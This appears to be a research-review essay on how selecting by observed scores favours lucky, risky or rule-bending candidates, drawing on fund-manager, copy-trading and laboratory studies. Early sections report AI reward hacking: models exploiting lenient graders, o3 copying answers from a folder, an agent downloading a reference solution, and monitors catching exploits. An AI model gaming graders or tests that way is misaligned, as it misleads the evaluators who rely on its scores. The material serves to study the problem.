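But the chance of 20 rounds without a loss is 0.99^20, or 82%. A selector who looks at 20 rounds will usually see no losses and a total gain of 20, while an honest candidate that reliably earns 0.5 per round will show only 10.

A longer record helps less when there are many candidates. One candidate using this strategy has a 37% chance of having no loss in 100 rounds. With ten such candidates whose losses are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one has a perfect record and so beats the honest candidate.

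This is tail risk, which the usual signs of volatility don't reveal. The strategy's results have a standard deviation of 20 per round, but a perfect record has no spread. A selector who tries to avoid erratic candidates by dropping those with the most variable records would keep this one.

The harm left out of the measured outcome can also fall on someone else, or on something nobody measures. An agent that closes sales by lying may look excellent until customers ask for refunds. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and Liu, 2025) describes a similar weakness in training on human feedback. People often rate an answer by how well they expect it to turn out, and the answer can influence that expectation. Showing raters plausible simulated outcomes before they gave feedback reduced the resulting misalignment. The paper's theory suggests that this can work even if the AI's own model of the world supplies the outcomes.

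### Why pay schemes fail to screen out imitators

Investors face this problem when they pay fund managers for good results. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. These managers can also capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 10% every year. An unskilled manager can imitate that record by taking a bet each year that gains 10% with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, and otherwise loses everything. The bet is fair, so it gives investors no extra return on average. But the imitator has a 62% chance of matching the skilled manager's record for five years and a 39% chance of matching it for ten.

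If investors pay only after five years, an imitator can still expect to collect 62% of a skilled manager's fee. Taking back bonuses after a loss recovers money from the imitators who failed, but not from those who have been lucky so far. A penalty for poor results also affects skilled managers who have bad luck, so a harsh one may drive them away too. Foster and Young find that imitators still collect a substantial share of the fees under all three measures.

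Measuring skill is easier than paying for it. Foster and Young note that some performance measures can't be manipulated, although standard statistical tests can be. Their paper *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* shows that managers can game such tests by trading options, and proposes a test that assumes almost nothing about how returns behave. The test's basic assumption is that an unskilled manager's expected gain over the market is zero in every period, whatever happened before.

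As long as a fund can't lose more than all its money, an unskilled manager's chance of ever multiplying its value k times relative to the market is at most 1/k. To get that chance down to 5%, investors would have to see a twentyfold gain. That would take about 32 years at 10% a year, longer than most investors could wait.

Pay can still affect how managers behave. *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers who may give up profitable trades for losing ones that temporarily make them look more skilled. The best way for them to do this is to take hidden tail risk. Long-term contracts that adjust the dates of payment can deter it. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because persuading a skilled manager not to gamble is a different task from keeping out unskilled ones.

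### When exploits are out of reach

A flawed grader does no harm if the candidates never exploit the flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on math problems, using other language models as graders, some of which would accept a lone "{" as correct. But the model used any of 14 known tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers before training, and it learned none of them in training runs of 300 steps. At that rate, a batch of 500 answers would have only about a 5% chance of containing a trick, and the grader might still reject it.

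The researchers then planted the tricks in the model's fine-tuning data. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs, all of them on hard problems. The researchers had multiplied how often the model used each trick by how often the grader accepted it, and in all 12 runs the trick with the highest product took over first. The trick that the grader accepted most often took over first in only six. In two other runs, blocking the leading trick delayed exploitation by just 10 and 20 steps before another trick took over.

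The same product gives the chance of a successful exploit in a single draw of best-of-n, so the number of attempts alone can be misleading. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the testing organization METR reports that it first looked for cheating among unusually high-scoring runs. When its staff read every run on three groups of tasks, they found far more attempts, because many had failed and so had not earned high scores. Selection on scores would have discarded those failures and kept the successes.

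Models vary widely in how often they attempt exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Rates can be much higher on harder tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted exploits about 80% of the time on an early version of one test. At that rate, a selector choosing from even a small batch of runs will probably encounter an exploit attempt.

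Whether an agent breaks the rules depends on the setting as well as the model. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a large log file, but a nearby folder held the answers. OpenAI's o3 copied them. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. Such changes cut the exploit rate by 88% without lowering the rate of correct solutions.

The selector also has to reward the exploit. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had one model propose several next steps and another choose the step that seemed to make the most progress. The second model never saw the final score. Exploits made up 0.9% of successful attempts without this selection and 0.7% with it. In one worrying case, the second model kept choosing steps that led the agent to download and read the reference solution.

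Selection on scores can coincide with less cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a loop rewrote an agent's code and used a numeric grade to choose among the versions. On programming tasks not used in the selection, the cheating rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for a later version and 32% for a still later one.

### Penalties for getting caught

An exploit wins only if it still comes out ahead after any penalty. What that requires depends on how the selector uses the scores.

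With best-of-n, the chance of getting caught matters much more than the size of the penalty. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the exploits in the first example and sets their scores to zero. Only 0.05% of outputs are then successful exploits, so the chance that one wins a batch of 500 falls from 92% to 22%. In a batch of 5,000, the chance is 92% again. Lowering the score of caught exploits from zero to minus one million would change nothing as long as some honest output scores above zero, because caught exploits lose either way.

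The size of the penalty matters more when the selector averages an agent's score over many tasks. If a shortcut adds 10 points when it succeeds and the monitor catches it 10% of the time, the shortcut adds an average of 9 points per task before penalties. A penalty of more than 90 points each time the agent is caught would remove the advantage.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their simulated rule systems by up to 20. Their model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the known ones. One reason may be that the training rewarded strategies partly for their rank within a batch, so a larger penalty had little effect unless it changed the ranking.

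In practice, evaluators may disagree about how much to penalize an exploit they catch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR estimated how long a software task this OpenAI model can complete. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts, and METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

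### Rule-bending without variance

Rule-bending can make a candidate's score vary less between runs. Wahi cites a set of 47 contract-analysis cases on which a system passed 68.1% honestly and 100% with an exploit. If chance decided each honest pass independently, the honest score would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs, while an exploit that always works would give the same score every time.

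Selection can therefore favor either rule-bending or variance without favoring the other. The volatile agents, for example, beat steadier ones without breaking any rule. Fixing the grader removes an exploit but does not address volatility. A strategy that hides rare, large losses can have both problems, and a short retest will usually miss it because a rare loss is unlikely to occur in so few rounds.

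## Laboratory experiments: people who can see and copy the top earners

The harm from lucky scores depends partly on how people respond to them. A selector who knows that luck produced a result can ignore it. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people ignore such results by showing them what others earned from a risky choice and then giving them the same choice. The experimenters set the odds, so they know how much of the top earners' success was due to luck.

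### The Copy Trading experiment

On platforms such as eToro, investors can see what other users have earned from trading and automatically copy a trader they choose. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested a small version of such a platform in a Heidelberg laboratory with 176 subjects.

Each subject first chose one of four lotteries, and this choice measured how much risk they were willing to take. They then chose one of four assets, which all started at a price of 100 and ran for up to 40 periods. Subjects could sell at any time, and their earnings depended on the selling price. Unless they crashed, the risky assets were equally likely to go up or down in each period. A crash permanently fixed the price at 50. The last column below is calculated from these odds.

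| Asset | Price change each period | Chance of a crash each period | Average value if held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 100 |
| B | up 5% or down 4% | none | 122 |
| C | up 5.5% or down 3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | up 10% or down 3% | 4% | 118 |

Asset D resembles the volatile agents in the earlier example, because its results vary the most and its average is lower than B's or C's. Someone who holds D to the end has about an 80% chance of seeing it crash. But if it doesn't crash, its final price averages nearly 400, far more than B or C is likely to reach. The people at the top of a list of past earnings will therefore tend to be those who held D and were lucky.

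All subjects chose an asset in each of two blocks. A control group of 80 just repeated the choice. Before choosing again, another 48 subjects saw a list of the controls' assets and earnings from the first block, ranked from highest to lowest earnings. The last 48 saw the same list and could also press a button to copy someone on it. A copier received whatever that person had earned in the second block, without knowing which asset it would come from.

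This design separates the effect of seeing other people's results from the effect of being able to copy them. The table shows how many subjects chose D, with copiers counted by the asset their leader (the person they copied) had held in the first block.

| Group | Chose D in the first block | Chose D in the second block |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 15% | 32.5% |
| Saw the ranking | 23% | 47.9% |
| Saw the ranking and could copy | 31% | 65% |

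Of the 17 subjects who copied someone, 12 copied the top earner and 15 copied a person who had held D. The ranking also seems to have influenced the 31 subjects who could have copied but didn't, since 16 of them chose D themselves.

Almost none of these subjects had seemed to want so much risk. The experimenters had matched each lottery to an asset, so a subject's choice of lottery predicted which asset would suit them. Only 3 of the 176 chose the lottery matched to D.

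But the second-block figures overstate the effect of the ranking. The two groups that later saw the ranking already chose D more often in the first block, before anyone had seen it. About half of the final 32-point gap between the controls and the copying group existed at the start, and the paper's tests of second-block choices don't adjust for this.

It is fairer to compare only subjects who had not held D in the first block. The *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2019) gives the counts, and it agrees with the working paper on the second-block choices. Of these subjects, 18 of 68 controls (26%) switched to D, compared with 16 of 37 (43%) who saw the ranking. In the copying group, at least 19 of 33 (58%) switched to D or copied someone who had held it. The effect is still present in this comparison, but the evidence comes from only a few dozen people.

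Seeing the list also made people hold D for longer. Controls who chose D sold it after about 11 periods on average, while people in the other two groups who chose it for themselves sold it after about 21. The chance of a crash is 36% within 11 periods and 58% within 21.

The screen showed the ranking five people at a time, and subjects had to click to see more. Of those who could copy, 29% never looked past the top five, compared with 4% of those who could only look. The subjects who stopped at the top five saw none of D's bad results.

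More cautious subjects were more likely to copy. In the simplest analysis, subjects who chose a lottery one step safer were about 33 percentage points more likely to copy. This estimate is rough because there were only 48 subjects, and the evidence for it weakened when the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

### Why the copiers earned more

The group that could copy had the highest average earnings of the three. This was mostly because the top earner, whom 12 subjects had copied, unexpectedly switched to asset B in the second block and did well with it. That person had earned the most by taking risks, and asset B was a safer choice.

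Apesteguia and colleagues don't count this in favor of copying. They argue that a lucky payoff doesn't make a bad decision good, so welfare has to be judged by what subjects could know when they chose. The 12 copiers also all got the same result. If their leader had kept D until it crashed, all 12 would have ended with 50.

Judging a decision before its outcome is known requires knowing how much risk the subject wanted, and the experiment supports more than one answer. Even in the first block, 41% of subjects chose a riskier asset than their lottery choice predicted. Their lottery choices may have reflected their true preferences, or they may feel differently about risk when investing. The researchers conclude that the ranking and the copy button distorted choices under either interpretation.

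The case against D is fairly strong even if this remains unsettled. By the paper's calculations, someone who cares only about average earnings should prefer C, and only someone who likes risk should choose D. The abstract of *Copy Trading* as published in *Management Science* still concludes that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking, but no longer says that it reduces welfare.

### Copying the outcome or the strategy

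Subjects who see a winner learn both what the winner did and how it turned out, and either could explain why they take more risk. *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (van Tilburg and Mahadevan, 2019) separates the two in an experiment. Its 96 online participants chose six times between a certain $1.10 and a 50% chance of $2, so the gamble was worth 10 cents less on average.

Before choosing, each participant saw the record of one supposed earlier player, assigned at random. One record showed five gambles and one safe choice, with total earnings of $11.10. Another showed the same choices but earnings of $1.10. A third showed two gambles and average earnings.

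Participants who saw the lucky gambler then gambled 2.56 times on average, compared with 1.33 times for those who saw the unlucky gambler and 1.59 times for those who saw the average player. The two gamblers had made identical choices, so only their luck can explain the difference between the first two groups.

Following the winner cost little, about 12 cents on expected earnings of around $6.40. The paper's figures for this experiment imply a cost six times as large, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. The incentives were also weak, because only one randomly chosen participant received the money earned in the task.

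In a second experiment, 98 participants could choose whose record to see. Most (56%) picked the average player, 33% picked the most successful and 11% the least successful. Those who saw the most successful player's record gambled 3.22 times on average, compared with 1.89 times in a control group that saw no records. But people who like to gamble may also be more interested in successful players, so the first experiment, which assigned the records at random, is better evidence that seeing a successful player's record changes behavior.

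An earlier study, *Imitation and luck* (Offerman and Schotter, 2009), let subjects look at people who had already faced a risky decision, ranked by success, before making the same decision themselves. According to the fuller abstract of the 2007 working paper, subjects mostly looked up and imitated lucky risk-takers, even though they could have used other people's records to work out the right answer.

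Offerman and Schotter's second experiment used a takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value. The seller knows the value and accepts only if the bid is high enough. In one version, people tend to bid too much because they forget that the seller will accept a high bid for a bad company. In the other, they tend to bid too little. Subjects imitated successful bidders in both versions, which increased overbidding in the first and reduced underbidding in the second. Imitating the winner was never the best available strategy, but it helped people who had been bidding too cautiously.

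### People who are themselves on the ranking

Rankings may also encourage the people ranked to take more risk. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students for *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see their rank, even if their pay didn't depend on it. Students did so only when their pay depended on their rank.

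The later paper *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions* notes that these rankings were anonymous and private. The professionals therefore had no reputation to protect, and seem to have cared about rank for its own sake. They behaved like the weak contestants in contest theory, who gamble because playing safe would leave them behind.

That explanation is less likely to account for the Heidelberg results, because the subjects were students, the list ranked an earlier group instead of them, and nobody paid them for outperforming others.

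### An experiment in which seeing others reduced risk

Gortner and van der Weele (2019), in *Peer effects and risk sharing in experimental asset markets*, found the opposite effect. Their 278 subjects traded in markets of about ten people. One asset, shares in an ice-cream maker, paid 100 if the weather was hot. The other, shares in a glove maker, paid 100 if it was cold. Hot and cold weather were equally likely, and a trader with equal numbers of the two shares faced no risk from the weather.

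Traders began each of ten periods with ten shares of one kind and none of the other, and could trade toward a balance. The researchers measured a trader's risk as the difference between how many shares of each kind the trader held at the end of the period. Some traders saw only their own holdings. Others also saw, in real time, what the other four members of their group held and what each would earn in hot and in cold weather.

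Over the last five periods, the average difference was 4.7 shares for traders who saw only their own holdings and 3.7 for those who saw their group's. By the end of the experiment, seeing the group's holdings had reduced risk-taking by 27%. Traders who had earned much more or much less than the rest of their group seemed to respond by balancing their holdings.

An early version of the study, by Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele, linked the change to people's attitudes to risk. In the first 20 sessions, traders who had seen their group's holdings were more risk-averse afterward. The drop in risk-taking held up in eight further sessions, but the increase in risk aversion did not.

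One difference from the Heidelberg experiment is that the screen showed what each trader would earn in both hot and cold weather. A trader with ten ice-cream shares, for example, was listed with large earnings for hot weather and small earnings for cold. The Heidelberg list showed only the profit each person had actually made. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that showing the outcomes that didn't happen may have made the safer portfolios more noticeable.

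Not highlighting a winner may also matter. In another set of markets, Gortner and van der Weele gave a symbolic star to each period's top earner in the group. The average difference in the last five periods was then 4.3 shares, which undid more than half of the reduction. A star for the lowest earner had no such effect. But the evidence for the effect of the top earner's star depends largely on a jump in the final period, and the effect is not statistically significant without that period.

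The experiments differed in other ways too. The Heidelberg list covered 80 people, so its top earner had probably been much luckier than the best of five. The traders in Frankfurt played ten periods with the same group and could watch a lucky strategy fail the next time. They could also reduce their risk without lowering their average earnings. Apart from the stars, neither study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

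### Showing the quality of decisions as well as the results

Nobody in the Copy Trading experiment could predict prices, so past profits were no evidence of forecasting skill, and subjects who copied the top earners were clearly copying luck. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how well people identify skill when some of the top earners have it.

In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023) let 589 people recruited online pay a fee to replace their own choice with an earlier investor's. Five earlier investors were available, each with a quality rating that was lower if the investor had picked options clearly worse than others on offer. The two with low ratings had earned the most, £4.60 and £8.50, while the three with high ratings had earned £2.50 to £3.50.

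When subjects saw earnings but no quality ratings, only the two top earners attracted a substantial share of them. When subjects saw the ratings but not the earnings, those two lost almost all their followers. When subjects saw both, many moved to the better decision-makers, but the top earner was still the most popular individual, chosen by about 30% of those who delegated.

The instructions had explained that earnings were a very noisy sign of skill, partly because an investor's pay might have come from a task in which skill made no difference. Many subjects still followed the top earner, even with this warning and a better measure of skill.

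Some people delegated for reasons unrelated to finding a winner. In one task, subjects chose between winning on heads and winning on tails, and about half paid to have someone else choose. The researchers take this as a sign that people want to avoid blame for a bad result. They also found no link between a person's risk aversion and the decision to delegate. That casts some doubt on the Heidelberg finding that cautious people copy more, though the tasks were different.

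Another possible remedy, already used by some trading platforms, is to label investors by how much risk they take. Apesteguia and colleagues expect this to help only partly. With hundreds of thousands of traders to rank, those who take the most risk within each category would probably still rank highest in it. They think it may be more useful to advise people to copy several traders with different investments.

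They also suspect that real platforms encourage more risk than their laboratory did, because people join platforms to copy others and may have more faith in the leaders' skill. But people on a platform can stop copying after a loss. The Heidelberg subjects had only one chance to copy, and Freer and colleagues' subjects learned their results only at the end, so neither group could learn from following the wrong person. All the candidates in these experiments were human, and nobody has shown that people react the same way to a ranking of AI agents.

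## Market records: funds, fund managers and copied traders

Fund records show how investors and managers behaved over decades, with large sums at stake. They are harder to interpret than the experiments because no experimenter set the odds. If last year's top funds turn out to be unusually risky, or their success doesn't last, investors may have selected managers who gamble, managers may have changed their behavior to attract investors' money, or failed funds may be missing from the data.

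### Records without the failures

A mutual fund pools investors' money. When a fund performs badly, the company that runs it often closes it or merges it into another, and some databases then delete its history. *Survivorship bias* is the distortion caused by failed candidates dropping out of the record. It makes the average fund look better than it was. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that it can also make performance look predictable when it isn't.

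This happens when some funds are riskier than others. Suppose there are equal numbers of calm and risky funds, and every fund's true average return is zero. Yearly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for calm funds and 20 for risky ones. Any fund that loses more than 10% in a year closes, and the database keeps only funds that survive two years.

| Return in the first year | Share of these funds that are risky | Average return in the second year |
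|---|---|---|
| −10% to −5% | 33% | 3.5% |
| −5% to 0% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 0% to 5% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 5% to 10% | 33% | 3.5% |
| Over 10% | 91% | 9.2% |

The first year's winners seem to win again, although no fund has any skill. Most of these winners are risky funds, and the database has dropped every risky fund that had a very bad second year. The risky funds that remain averaged 10.2% that year. Calm funds rarely lose 10%, so dropping the failures barely changes their average. If the database included the second-year failures, every row would average zero.

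In the first row, the worst survivors did better the next year than the middling ones, which gives researchers a way to detect the problem. *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1997) reports this pattern in a repeat of the simulation by Brown and colleagues. The simulation started with 600 equally good funds and dropped the worst 10% each year, which left 393 after four years. When the survivors were split into two halves, past winners appeared to keep winning, but splitting them into eight groups produced a J shape, with the worst group rebounding. In real mutual funds, later performance had risen almost steadily from the worst group to the best, so Hendricks and colleagues concluded that performance really does persist in the short run.

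Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by picking a past date and following every fund that existed then. Elton, Gruber and Blake did this in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996) for funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out its returns.

In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) measured survivorship bias with data on 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. Those 725 had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by only 0.07 points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

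Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample because US funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. A return from the sample's last year has counted toward only one decision about closing the fund, while an earlier return has counted toward several. The fund company Dimensional's more recent *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* reports that from 1991 to 2020, the median US stock fund's risk-adjusted return was −0.84% a year among survivors and −1.44% among all funds.

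In the data of Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, leaving out dead funds made performance look less persistent, the opposite of the simulated result. Leaving them out can have this effect when funds close after several bad years. If a fund closes when its total loss over two years exceeds 10%, one that lost 9% in the first year stays in the database only if it loses no more than about 1% in the second. The first-year losers that remain are therefore mostly those that recovered. Without knowing when funds close, a researcher can't tell whether the bias creates false persistence or hides real persistence.

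These studies show that the records are biased. They don't show that anyone selected a risky fund, although a person who trusted such a record might well do so. A developer who keeps test results only for the agents still in use would also have a biased record.

### Funds that start in private

Some fund companies deliberately create a record without failures. In *incubation*, a company privately starts several funds with a little of its own money. After a trial period, it opens some to the public and closes the rest.

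*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds outperformed other funds by 3.5% during incubation, after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money than other funds when they opened to the public, but then stopped outperforming them. *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds* (Gibson and Finke, 2014) cites a larger reversal found by Ackerman and Loughran. In their study, the average incubated fund beat the market by 3.58 percentage points during incubation and trailed it by 4.23 points after opening.

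Luck could easily account for the early lead. Suppose a company starts many equally good funds whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 5 points, and opens the better half after a year. The opened funds will have beaten their true average by about 4 points. But their returns would then only fall back to that average, so luck doesn't explain why funds would go on to trail the market.

Special treatment may explain part of the drop. Palmiter and Taha (2009) report in *Star Creation* that some companies subsidize their incubated funds and stop once the public can buy them. Like an evaluation shortcut, the subsidy raises returns during the trial but doesn't benefit later investors. US rules bar companies from marketing a fund on returns from before it was registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a company may register its funds first, run the trial, and advertise the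 winners without mentioning the losers.

It is less clear whether incubation favors risky funds. An earlier paper, Evans (2009), *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, compared funds that companies opened with funds they closed. The opened funds had earned over 13 percentage points more per year, but their risk-adjusted returns were not statistically significantly different. One of the adjustments subtracted the average return of funds with the same investment objective, so much of the gap may reflect which kinds of investment had recently done well. Companies seem to have favored funds whose risks happened to pay off, but those funds weren't necessarily more volatile than the ones they closed.

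Gibson and Finke found that, among the 389 incubated funds in their sample of 1,698, investors put more money into those whose returns at launch were more positively skewed, meaning they included occasional very large gains. They argue that this gives companies a reason to fill incubated funds with lottery-like stocks, because the best of several such funds is likely to have a spectacular record. Their evidence is stronger on what investors buy than on whether companies deliberately choose such stocks.

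Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies opened to the public had underperformed during incubation. The release of these underperforming funds was associated with lower relative risk and with investment objectives that were attracting a lot of money. Because companies earn fees on the funds they sell, they may prefer a cautious fund with a mediocre record to a riskier fund with higher returns that few investors want.

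Incubation is mainly evidence that funds are selected for luck and that the public record is then biased. Evans found that researchers could remove the bias by excluding young funds, or returns from before a fund received its ticker symbol, but not by excluding small funds. AI developers create a similar bias when they test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result.

### Where investors send their money

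After a fund opens, investors select it by buying in. *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (Sirri and Tufano, 1998) studied 690 US stock funds from 1971 to 1990 and found that new money went disproportionately to the top performers, while investors hardly punished the worst funds. Among funds in the top fifth of their category, moving up five percentiles brought in extra money worth 8.4% of the fund's assets, compared with between 0% and 1.4% elsewhere in the ranking.

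Most of the sample covered only surviving funds, so it could have left out withdrawals from the worst ones. But the pattern was similar from 1987 to 1990, when the data included nearly all the funds that had closed.

Research that Sirri and Tufano reviewed had found that the worst funds tended to stay bad, while evidence that the best stayed good was mixed. Yet investors reacted most strongly to differences in past returns among the top funds, where those returns predicted later performance less reliably.

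Fund managers have a reason to gamble, because their fees grow with the size of the fund and finishing at the top attracts much more new money. Suppose a fund can either be certain of finishing at the 80th percentile or take an even chance of finishing at the 60th or at the very top. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, finishing at the 60th instead of the 80th would reduce new money by about 3% of the fund's assets, while finishing at the top would increase it by about 33% of assets. The gamble would therefore bring in about 15% of assets more on average. A fund at the 50th percentile would gain nothing on average from an even chance of finishing at the 30th or the 70th.

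Investors did not seem to want volatility for its own sake. Among funds with similar past rankings, the more volatile ones attracted slightly less money, although the estimate was imprecise. If investors select risky funds, it is probably because those funds reach the top of the rankings more often.

Ranking funds by estimated skill instead of raw returns can still favor funds with noisy estimates. In *Improved Forecasting of Mutual Fund Alphas and Betas*, Mamaysky, Spiegel and Zhang used a standard statistical model to estimate how much each manager's skill added to returns. The top tenth of the resulting ranking was full of the funds with the largest estimation errors rather than the best funds, and the bottom tenth was full of high-error funds too. The theory of steady and volatile candidates predicts this pattern when some scores are noisier than others.

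To fix this, they checked the model's past forecasts for each fund separately and used its current forecast only if the earlier ones had some success. Like the rule that drops the noisiest boxes, this method excludes some candidates before ranking the rest.

The most direct evidence on gambling by bad funds comes from Mark Morley's thesis at the London School of Economics. Morley tested the idea that poor-quality funds raise their volatility and so turn up among both the best and the worst performers. Some poor funds did earn extremely high returns over short periods, using extreme, short-lived strategies that involved a lot of trading. They then did worse than comparable funds over the next one to five years, with or without adjusting for risk. An investor who bought the previous quarter's top-performing funds would therefore have bought some poor funds that had gambled.

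Together, these studies support the claim that selecting on returns favors risky funds. They don't show how much of investors' money ended up in those funds, because Morley tracked the funds' performance and Sirri and Tufano tracked the flows of money.

### Whether managers gamble to catch up

A manager who knows how investors choose funds may change a fund's risk during the year. Brown, Harlow and Starks proposed in 1996 that the funds in a category compete in an annual tournament. A fund that is behind at midyear has little to lose, so they expected its manager to take more risk in the second half. Using monthly returns, they found that trailing funds increased their risk relative to leading ones.

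In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1995), Chevalier and Ellison estimated how the flow of new money into funds depended on performance, using a sample from 1982 to 1992. They used this to work out whether a fund would benefit from more risk or less, given its return so far that year. They then compared the funds' stock holdings in September and December, and found that funds had changed their risk in the direction expected from these incentives.

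Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, disputed the result obtained from monthly returns. Even if returns are independent and follow a bell curve, a volatility estimate from the six monthly returns in half a year is typically off by about a third, compared with about 6% for an estimate from 125 daily returns. Using daily returns, Busse no longer found evidence that trailing funds increased their risk.

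Busse attributed the difference to correlation between successive daily returns, which biased the monthly volatility estimates. But Goriaev, Nijman and Werker later found that tournament tests were less sensitive to such correlation when they used monthly returns rather than daily ones. The dispute over which returns to use affects Chevalier and Ellison's result less because they examined the funds' holdings.

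The newer *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) suggests that the leaders may be the ones who change how much risk they take. It models a contest with one prize among equally able contestants, who choose how much risk to take, up to a limit. With three or more contestants, everyone starts at the limit. Near the end, the trailing contestants stay there, while the leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough.

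For example, suppose a leader faces two rivals who are tied, and each rival's remaining return has a standard deviation of 10 points. With a 2-point lead, a leader who plays safe wins only about 34% of the time, because at least one rival is likely to get lucky. Matching the rivals' risk raises this to 39%. With a 10-point lead, the leader wins 71% of the time by playing safe and 63% by matching the rivals' risk.

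Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily fund returns from 1999 to 2022, and the results fit it. Funds in the top fifth of their category at the end of June then reduced their annualized volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. The funds furthest ahead reduced it most, and funds with similar leads cut risk more when less of the year remained.

Trailing funds also reduced their volatility by 0.34 points, a result that neither this model nor the original tournament theory predicts. The researchers suggest that managers who are behind worry about losing their jobs. If so, the threat of being fired made trailing managers more cautious, much as a rule that discards the worst candidates favors steady ones.

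The effect may also have changed over time. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, poor performers took more risk toward the end of the year, but not after. It links weaker risk-shifting to periods when new money was less concentrated in the top funds. This would fit the results of Chen and colleagues, whose data begin in 1999, but it doesn't settle Busse's objection to the earlier evidence.

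Some researchers still think the evidence supports the finding that lagging funds take more risk. Knowledge at Wharton describes a paper that refers to "ample evidence" for it and argues that these funds' buying pushes up the prices of riskier stocks.

These studies examine how fund managers respond to incentives, so even if trailing managers do gamble, that alone doesn't show that investors end up choosing them. And if leading managers become cautious once they are well ahead, a fund's volatility late in the year may understate the risk it took to gain its lead.

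### Pushing up prices and hiding losses

A manager can also improve a fund's record without changing its risk. US stock funds generally calculate their value from each stock's last traded price that day. Suppose a fund holds $100 million in small companies' shares, and its manager buys a few more just before the market closes. If this raises the closing prices by 1%, the fund's reported value rises by about $1 million, even though the fund couldn't sell all its shares at those prices.

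Regulators regard this practice as illegal. Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) found strong evidence in *Leaning for the Tape* that some managers did it at the end of each quarter, especially at year-end. Stock funds did unusually well on the last trading day and unusually badly on the next. The inflation added up to about 0.5% a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2% for funds that held small ones. An index of funds holding small, fast-growing companies had unusual gains totaling 4.35 points a year on the last days of quarters and unusual losses totaling 3.45 points on the following days.

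The evidence suggested that the year's best-performing funds were pushing up prices. They had the largest rises and reversals, and the stocks they held rose more at the end of the year than other stocks of similar size and recent performance. Trading records showed a burst of trades and higher prices in the last few minutes of the quarter. The researchers also considered whether managers just behind the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, pushed up prices to beat it, but they found no unusual cluster of funds just above the index's return.

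This matches the incentives that Sirri and Tufano found. A small improvement brings in the most new money when a fund is already near the top. Moving performance forward gives the fund a worse start to the next period, but a top fund has less to lose from this because it may not be near the top again.

Here too, managers were responding to incentives, this time by bending the rules. Selection can make the problem worse, because a fund that inflates its year-end value may overtake an honest rival and receive money that would have gone to that rival. The inflation reverses on the next trading day, after the year's ranking has been set.

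Hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, often hold assets with no daily market price, so managers have more freedom in reporting what those assets are worth. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, examined the monthly returns reported by many of these funds. Small gains were far more common than small losses, with a sharp drop in the number of returns just below zero. This drop was absent in the three months before an audit and in funds whose assets were easy to sell. It appeared in defunct funds as well as live ones, so survivorship bias probably doesn't explain it.

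Bollen and Pool concluded that some managers avoid reporting losses in order to attract and keep investors. An investor who chose funds with few losing months might therefore favor the ones that misreport.

### Traders with followers

On real copy-trading platforms, traders know that others may copy them, and this can change how they trade.

Pelster and Hofmann (2018), in *About the Fear of Reputational Loss*, studied the disposition effect among traders on eToro. This effect is the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. It was stronger in traders with followers than in those without, and it increased when a trader gained followers for the first time. One explanation is that a trader who sells at a loss has to admit a mistake in front of the people copying them.

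This is a response to having followers and doesn't show that followers choose the riskiest traders, but it could make a trader's record misleading. If a trader closes ten positions at a small profit and keeps one large loser open, a list of closed trades shows ten wins and no losses. A ranking would have to include the current value of open positions to reveal the loss.

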